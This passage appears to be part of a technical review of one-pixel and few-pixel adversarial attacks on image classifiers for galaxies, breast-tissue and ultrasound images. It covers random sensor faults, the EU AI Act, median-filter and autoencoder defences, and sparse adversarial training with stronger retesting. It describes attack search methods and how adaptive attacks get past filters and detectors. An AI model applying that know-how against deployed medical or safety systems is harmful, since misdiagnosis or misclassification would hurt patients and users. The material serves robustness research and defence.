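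Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, tried changing the network's design instead. A galaxy has no natural "up", so its class should not depend on how the picture is turned. They built networks that apply the same filters at several orientations, and in some cases to mirror images too, so the networks do not have to learn the symmetry from examples. They ran a one-pixel search on 3,542 photographs of real galaxies, with 400 candidates and up to 200 generations per photograph. The table shows the share of photographs on which the search succeeded.

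| Number of orientations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | 3.60% | 1.90% | 1.90% | 2.35% | 3.15% |
| Rotations and reflections | 2.20% | 1.75% | 2.05% | 2.31% | Not tested |

An ordinary convolutional network failed on 3.60% of the photographs (about 128), while the best network failed on 1.75% (62). That difference is too large to be due to chance, but adding more orientations did not keep lowering the rate. The symmetric networks were also more accurate on unaltered photographs, so some of the improvement may come from larger margins rather than the symmetry itself.

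These results also cast doubt on latent distance as a measure of robustness. The network with the fewest failures moved its misclassified images a shorter distance than the ordinary network did. A network with 16 orientations moved them about twice as far as the ordinary network, but it failed more often than the first.

The search succeeded on 91% of images in one study and less than 4% in the other. The studies used different images, classes, networks and search settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The failure rate of one galaxy classifier is evidently of little use for predicting that of another.

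### Medical images

Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects dividing cells in microscope images of breast tissue. Pathologists count such cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The image patches were 64 by 64 pixels, and the study used only those that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. The researchers then used differential evolution, with 200 candidates and up to 100 generations, to try either to hide a dividing cell from the classifier or to make it report one in normal tissue.

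| | Hiding a dividing cell | Inventing a dividing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Patches attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Searches that stopped after the first candidates | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Successful attacks | 3,407 | 173 |
| Success rate as reported | 91% | 84% |
| Success rate over all patches | 64% | 0.2% |

The reported rates exclude searches that stopped immediately because the first 200 candidates all had nearly the same score. Korpihalkola and colleagues count those searches as failures, so the last row is the fairer measure. Changing one pixel could often make the classifier miss a dividing cell, but almost never made it detect one that wasn't there. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the classifier identifies dividing cells by large dark blobs, which a single pixel can't imitate.

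Each patch is a tiny part of a slide, and hiding one dividing cell lowers the count by one, so an attacker would probably have to alter many patches to change the overall assessment. A 64% success rate therefore does not mean that one pixel reverses a patient's diagnosis, although the paper's abstract suggests that it does. Pure yellow was the most common pixel colour, used in 2,214 of the attacks, and Korpihalkola and colleagues acknowledge that such a pixel may be easy to spot.

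Attacks on larger medical images seem to require changing more pixels. In *Attacking medical images with minimal noise*, Wang, Wildgruber and Wang (2024) attacked ResNet-50 networks on images of 224 by 224 pixels. Their method adds random noise to the whole image until the network misses the disease, then restores as many pixels as it can while the network still misses it.

| Images | Average pixels changed | Range |
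|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (emphysema) | 30 | 11–55 |
| Skin lesions | 18 | 7–35 |
| Retinas (diabetic damage) | 11 | 7–21 |

Each average is a smaller share of its image than one pixel is of a CIFAR-10 image. The true minimum could be lower, because the method can only keep pixels from its initial noise. Wang and colleagues considered a one-pixel attack impractical at this image size and did not test one. The initial noise worked on only 64% of the skin images, so the average for skin leaves out the images that were hardest to attack.

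Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025), in *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, tested both an attack and a fault on a ResNet-50 that classifies breast ultrasound images. The attack was a one-pixel search, and the fault was a single pixel set to black. Morshed and colleagues list a fall in accuracy from 88% to 69% for this kind of test, but they don't say which of the two changes caused it. A fall of 19 points would be far more worrying if it came from an ordinary dead pixel than if it came from a search.

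A black pixel is also an imperfect model of an ultrasound fault. The machine computes its image from echoes that many sensor elements receive, so a failed element tends to darken a strip of it instead of a single pixel.

### The worst pixel and a random one

The galaxy studies treat a searched pixel as a substitute for a faulty one. To see what this assumes, let $\pi(i,c)$ be the probability that a fault sets pixel $i$ to colour $c$, and let $e(i,c)$ be 1 if that change causes an error and 0 if it does not. The chance that a fault causes an error on a given image is

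$$P_{\text{fault}} = \sum_{i,c} \pi(i,c)\, e(i,c),$$

whereas a search asks only whether $e(i,c) = 1$ for at least one pixel and colour. If a proof shows that no such change exists, then $P_{\text{fault}}$ is zero whatever the faults are like. If a search finds one, $P_{\text{fault}}$ could still be almost anything from nearly zero to one.

Suppose 5 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels are vulnerable. A fault at a random position has a 5/1,024 chance of hitting one of them, or about 0.5%. If only a tenth of the possible colours cause an error there, the chance falls to 0.05%. If 30% of images have any vulnerable pixels, the average chance over all images is about 0.015%, or one error in every 6,800 faulty images. If one in every 1,000 images has a fault, a service that processes a million images a day would make one such error in about 6.8 million images, or roughly one a week.

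Measurements show a similar gap. On ResNet18, Zhao and colleagues' search succeeded for 28.4% of images and found about 37 vulnerable pixels in each of those. A randomly placed fault would therefore hit a known vulnerable pixel only about 1% of the time, and even then it would usually be the wrong colour to change the classification.

The breast-cancer study contains an accidental test of random faults. Each search began with 200 single-pixel changes spread over the patch and the range of colours. On 80,520 normal patches the search stopped there, and the most effective of the 200 changes moved the score by only about 0.001 on average. In total, about 16 million one-pixel changes had almost no effect. Patches with dividing cells were more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report how many of their first 200 changes caused an error.

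A cosmic ray strikes a new place each time, but a stuck pixel has the same position and colour in every image from that camera. Most stuck pixels may do no harm, but one might cause errors in, say, 2% of all images until someone replaces the sensor. An average over random faults would hide this, so a tester who knows where a camera's bad pixels are should add those pixels to stored images and count the errors.

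The same approach works for random faults. A tester can sample fault positions and values that match the real hardware, apply one fault to each of many images, and measure the error rate. If 10,000 independent trials produce no errors, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That is 10,000 queries in total, whereas Pandya and colleagues allowed up to 80,000 for a single photograph. Neither galaxy study reports such a test. A search can still find rarer failures and show developers which pixels and colours to examine.

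### Faults and attacks in the EU AI Act

European law also treats faults and attacks separately. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, within the system or in its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The next requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate.

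The article sets no pixel budget or minimum robust accuracy. A one-pixel search is most relevant to the paragraph on attacks, but a test with realistic random faults is more direct evidence for the paragraph on faults. A proof that no one-pixel change causes an error would be evidence for both.

Under the Act as adopted, these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Developers should check the current consolidated text of the Act before relying on these dates.

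## Making networks resist few-pixel changes, and testing them again

A tester who has found few-pixel failures can try to remove them by cleaning up each image before the network classifies it, or by training the network on the images that caused them. Either change produces a different system, so the old test results no longer apply.

### Filtering out the odd pixel

A median filter slides a small window over the image and replaces the pixel at its centre with the median of the values in the window. Suppose that a grey pixel with a value of 92 turns white, and that its 3 by 3 window then reads

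$$\begin{pmatrix} 90 & 92 & 95 \\ 91 & 255 & 94 \\ 89 & 93 & 96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Sorted, the nine values are 89, 90, 91, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96 and 255, so the filter sets the centre to 93. Without the fault, it would have set it to 92. The filter has reduced a change of 163 brightness steps to one. No other colour would have moved the result further, because the median must lie between the fourth and fifth of the eight unchanged values, 92 and 93. An attacker would have to turn five of the nine pixels white to make the filtered centre white.

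In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested the filter on images altered by Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack. The networks misclassified all of these images before filtering.

| Images | Filter | Ordinary accuracy, no filter | Ordinary accuracy, filtered | Altered images classified correctly after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 99.43% | 98.95% | 59–67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 94.84% | 89.29% | 85–88% |
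| ImageNet | 2 × 2 | 69.70% | 65.40% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 3 × 3 | 69.70% | 62.10% | 79–81% |

The filter lowers accuracy on unaltered images because it removes fine detail along with bad pixels. For example, a line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 window, so the filter erases it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by about one image in 18. In the earlier example of random sensor faults, only one faulty image in 6,800 led to an error, so filtering every image would cause far more errors than it prevented. Training the network on filtered images might recover some of the lost accuracy.

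Xu and colleagues preferred to use filtering to detect adversarial images. Their detector classifies both the original image and filtered copies, and flags the image if the class probabilities differ too much. Across eleven attacks, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it also flagged about 5% of normal images. Where attacks are rare, most flagged images would therefore be normal. If 1,000 of a million images were adversarial, the detector would catch about 850 and also flag about 50,000 normal images, so only about one flagged image in 60 would be adversarial.

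### Searching through the filter

In these tests, the attacks targeted the network alone, and the filter was applied to the resulting images. This models a sensor fault reasonably well, since a fault doesn't adapt to the software, but an attacker may know about the filter. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, therefore treated the filter as part of the network and searched for images that the whole system would misclassify.

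He et al. found an adversarial perturbation for every image they attacked. With a 3 by 3 filter on MNIST, the average L2 size of the perturbation was 1.29, compared with 1.38 without a filter. With a 2 by 2 filter on CIFAR-10, it was 0.205, compared with 0.214. These filters did not make the attack harder, and a 5 by 5 filter on MNIST made it easier, reducing the average size to 0.612. They also evaded the complete detector.

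However, their search could change every pixel, so it does not show how many an attacker would need to change. The five-of-nine rule suggests that a median filter offers some protection against a single-pixel change, and that attackers who can change more pixels would cluster their changes. A black-box search can test this with little extra work by running each candidate image through the filter and then the network.

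Su and colleagues did not expect one-pixel changes to evade such detectors much better than other few-pixel changes. They objected to the delay, since filtering an image and classifying it again takes time that a car or security camera may not have. In *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt used three networks to compare smoothing with data augmentation and with random noise added during training or testing.

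### Detecting and repairing one pixel

Other defences try to find the altered pixel and leave the rest of the image alone. Morshed and colleagues list several with very high scores:

- A method that selects suspicious patches and cleans them with Noise2Noise, a noise-removal network, had a 98.6% success rate against one-pixel changes on CIFAR-10. It can also alter legitimate details.
- A method that recovers the original image by optimisation (accelerated proximal gradient) restored 98.7% accuracy, but someone has to tune one of its settings by hand.
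- A variational autoencoder detected every one-pixel attack on breast-tissue images, but also raised false alarms on imaging artefacts.

A variational autoencoder learns to compress normal images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild an unusual pixel badly, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests that the image has been altered. The detector worked best with a distance that raises each difference to the seventh power. Suppose the rebuilt copy of a 64 by 64 colour image is off by 0.05 at almost all of its 12,288 values and by 0.5 at one altered value. The altered value contributes less than 1% of the total when the differences are squared, but more than 99% when they are raised to the seventh power.

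The review also reports that JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate to 12.5% and that an autoencoder recovered 16% accuracy on chest X-rays. Both attacks changed the whole image slightly, so these results are not evidence about single-pixel changes.

Morshed and colleagues do not report testing any of these defences against a search designed to get around them. Such a search could look for a pixel that the autoencoder rebuilds well, or use several fainter pixels instead of one bright one. The high scores are therefore better evidence about accidental faults and attackers unaware of the defence than about attackers who know of it. Morshed and colleagues call the field mostly reactive.

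### Training on the failures

Collecting a network's failures once and adding them to the training data is the simplest way to train on them, but the list soon goes out of date. Retraining changes the weights, and Zhao and colleagues found that different networks have mostly different vulnerable pixels. Adversarial training therefore repeats the search throughout training:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
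2. Search for a damaging perturbation of each image, using the current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the network's error on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_0 \le k} \; J(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the search, which has to be fast because it runs on every batch. Sparse-RS is too slow for this, and Zhong and Liu found that training with 20 steps of it achieved almost nothing. Their own sparse-PGD, which follows gradients, does much better in 20 steps. They used it in two training methods. Sparse adversarial training (sAT) follows the four steps above. The other method, sTRADES, applies an existing training method called TRADES, which minimises

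$$J(\theta, x, y) + \beta\, D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p$ stands for the network's class probabilities and $D$ measures how much they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same when a few pixels change.

Zhong and Liu adapted the search to its short run in training. They choose at random between sparse-PGD's two versions for each batch, and keep a set of pixels longer before abandoning it. They also let the search change more pixels in training than the later test allows, typically 120 when the test limit is 20.

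### Why the training is unstable

Even 20 steps per batch make training slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single step. This led to a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. One CIFAR-10 network classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step search, but its robust accuracy under the stronger sparse-AutoAttack ensemble was 0.0%. The network had learned to resist only the perturbations from the one-step search. It did better on those images than on clean ones, perhaps because the search uses the correct label to build each perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label.

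Adversarial training against dense changes can fail in a similar way when the one-step search makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether size was the problem here by shrinking the one-step perturbations to various fractions of their full strength, but accuracy never fell below 69.1%. The stronger attacks changed very different pixels, so the one-step search was evidently choosing the wrong ones. Remedies that adjust the size of the change did not solve this.

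Few-pixel training also has a rougher loss than dense training. A slight change in the weights may switch the search to a completely different set of pixels, which makes the training gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues derived a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, two perturbations within the usual L2 limit of 0.5 can be at most 1.0 apart, and two within the L-infinity limit of 8/255 can be at most 3.5 apart in L2 distance. Two perturbations that each repaint 120 pixels, with no pixels in common, can be 26.8 apart. The measured loss was rougher than in dense training even with a budget of one pixel.

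Training with 20 steps doesn't guarantee stability either. The 20-step version of sAT stops each search as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Without this early stop, it overfitted catastrophically.

Zhong and colleagues smoothed the loss by replacing hard labels with soft ones. The target might be 90% "cat" and 8% "dog" instead of 100% "cat", based on the network's earlier predictions. They combined this with the TRADES loss and random noise in a one-step method called Fast-LS-$\ell_0$. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks when an attack can change up to 20 pixels, with robust accuracy measured by sparse-AutoAttack.

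| Training | Search steps | Training time | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | – | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| sAT | 20 | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sAT with soft labels | 20 | 5 h 24 min | 80.4% | 55.5% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

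Soft labels raised sAT's robust accuracy by 19 points and lowered its ordinary accuracy by 4. The case for the newer methods over plain sTRADES is weaker. Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ gains 1.3 points of robust accuracy but loses 7.3 points of ordinary accuracy, so its main advantage is speed. Unless few-pixel changes are common, sTRADES looks like the better choice for a user who has time for the longer training.

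Training a network to resist few-pixel changes can leave its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. On traffic signs scaled to 224 by 224 pixels, sAT raised robust accuracy at 600 pixels from 0.3% to 85.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.8%.

### Retesting with a different search

Retesting a network with the same search used in its training can greatly overstate its robustness. Zhong and Liu tested two networks from an earlier attempt at few-pixel training, which used an older gradient-based search called PGD0. The networks' robust accuracy was 56.0% and 61.1% under PGD0, but 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

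Networks trained against sparse-PGD have a milder form of the same problem. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* retested sAT and sTRADES on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with a budget of 20 pixels.

| Search | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| PGD0 | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
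| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| GRS and sparse-AutoAttack combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

Retesting sAT with sparse-PGD alone would have given a robust accuracy of about 75%, more than twice the 34.8% measured with GRS. Zhong and Liu avoided this mistake by including Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients, in their ensemble. GRS lowered the sTRADES score by a further 3.4 points, but its small lead over Sparse-RS on sAT could be due to chance.

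The networks also resisted σ-zero, PGD0 and GreedyPixel, none of which was used in their training. But like sparse-PGD, these searches use gradients to choose pixels, and on these two networks the gradients are misleading. The correlation between a pixel's predicted and actual effect was negative (−0.24 for sAT and −0.17 for sTRADES), so the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be poor choices. Training against a gradient-based search seems partly to have made the networks resist few-pixel changes and partly to have made the damaging pixels harder to find with gradients.

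GRS also uses gradients. It measured 58.0% for sTRADES, but 87.2% without its rule of keeping only improvements. No measurement of single steps showed the gradient helping on sTRADES, so GRS's advantage over Sparse-RS there is still unexplained.

Varying the pixel budget can reveal this problem even before a better search is available. The next table shows sAT's robust accuracy on 1,000 images, using the better result from sparse-PGD's two versions. GRS₀ is the simpler variant of GRS.

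| Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 78.1% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 77.2% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| 30 | 72.0% | 19.5% | 19.7% |

Under sparse-PGD, raising the budget from 5 pixels to 30 lowers the network's accuracy by only 8 points. An attacker who can change 30 pixels ought to do much more damage than that, so such a small drop should make a tester suspect that the attack is searching poorly.

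At 20 pixels, sTRADES keeps 56.3% accuracy even against the combined attacks, whereas networks trained against dense changes keep 3% to 12% under GRS. The true figure for sTRADES is probably lower, because a GRS₀ run with 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered it to 55.3% on its own. How much lower is unknown, because no few-pixel verifier yet handles networks of this size.

The searches give much closer results for Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ than for sTRADES, where the gap was about 20 points. For Fast-LS-$\ell_0$, Zhong and colleagues measured 65.4% with Sparse-RS and 67.2% and 67.7% with the two versions of sparse-PGD. This suggests that smoother training leaves the gradients more informative, although the GRS tests did not include this network.

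Retesting should also vary the shape of the perturbation. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained with sAT had 61.2% robust accuracy when 200 scattered pixels could change, but only 10.0% when the 200 pixels formed two 10 by 10 patches. Training against such patches raised the accuracy on them to 35.8%, so a developer who expects dirt or stickers should train and test with patches.
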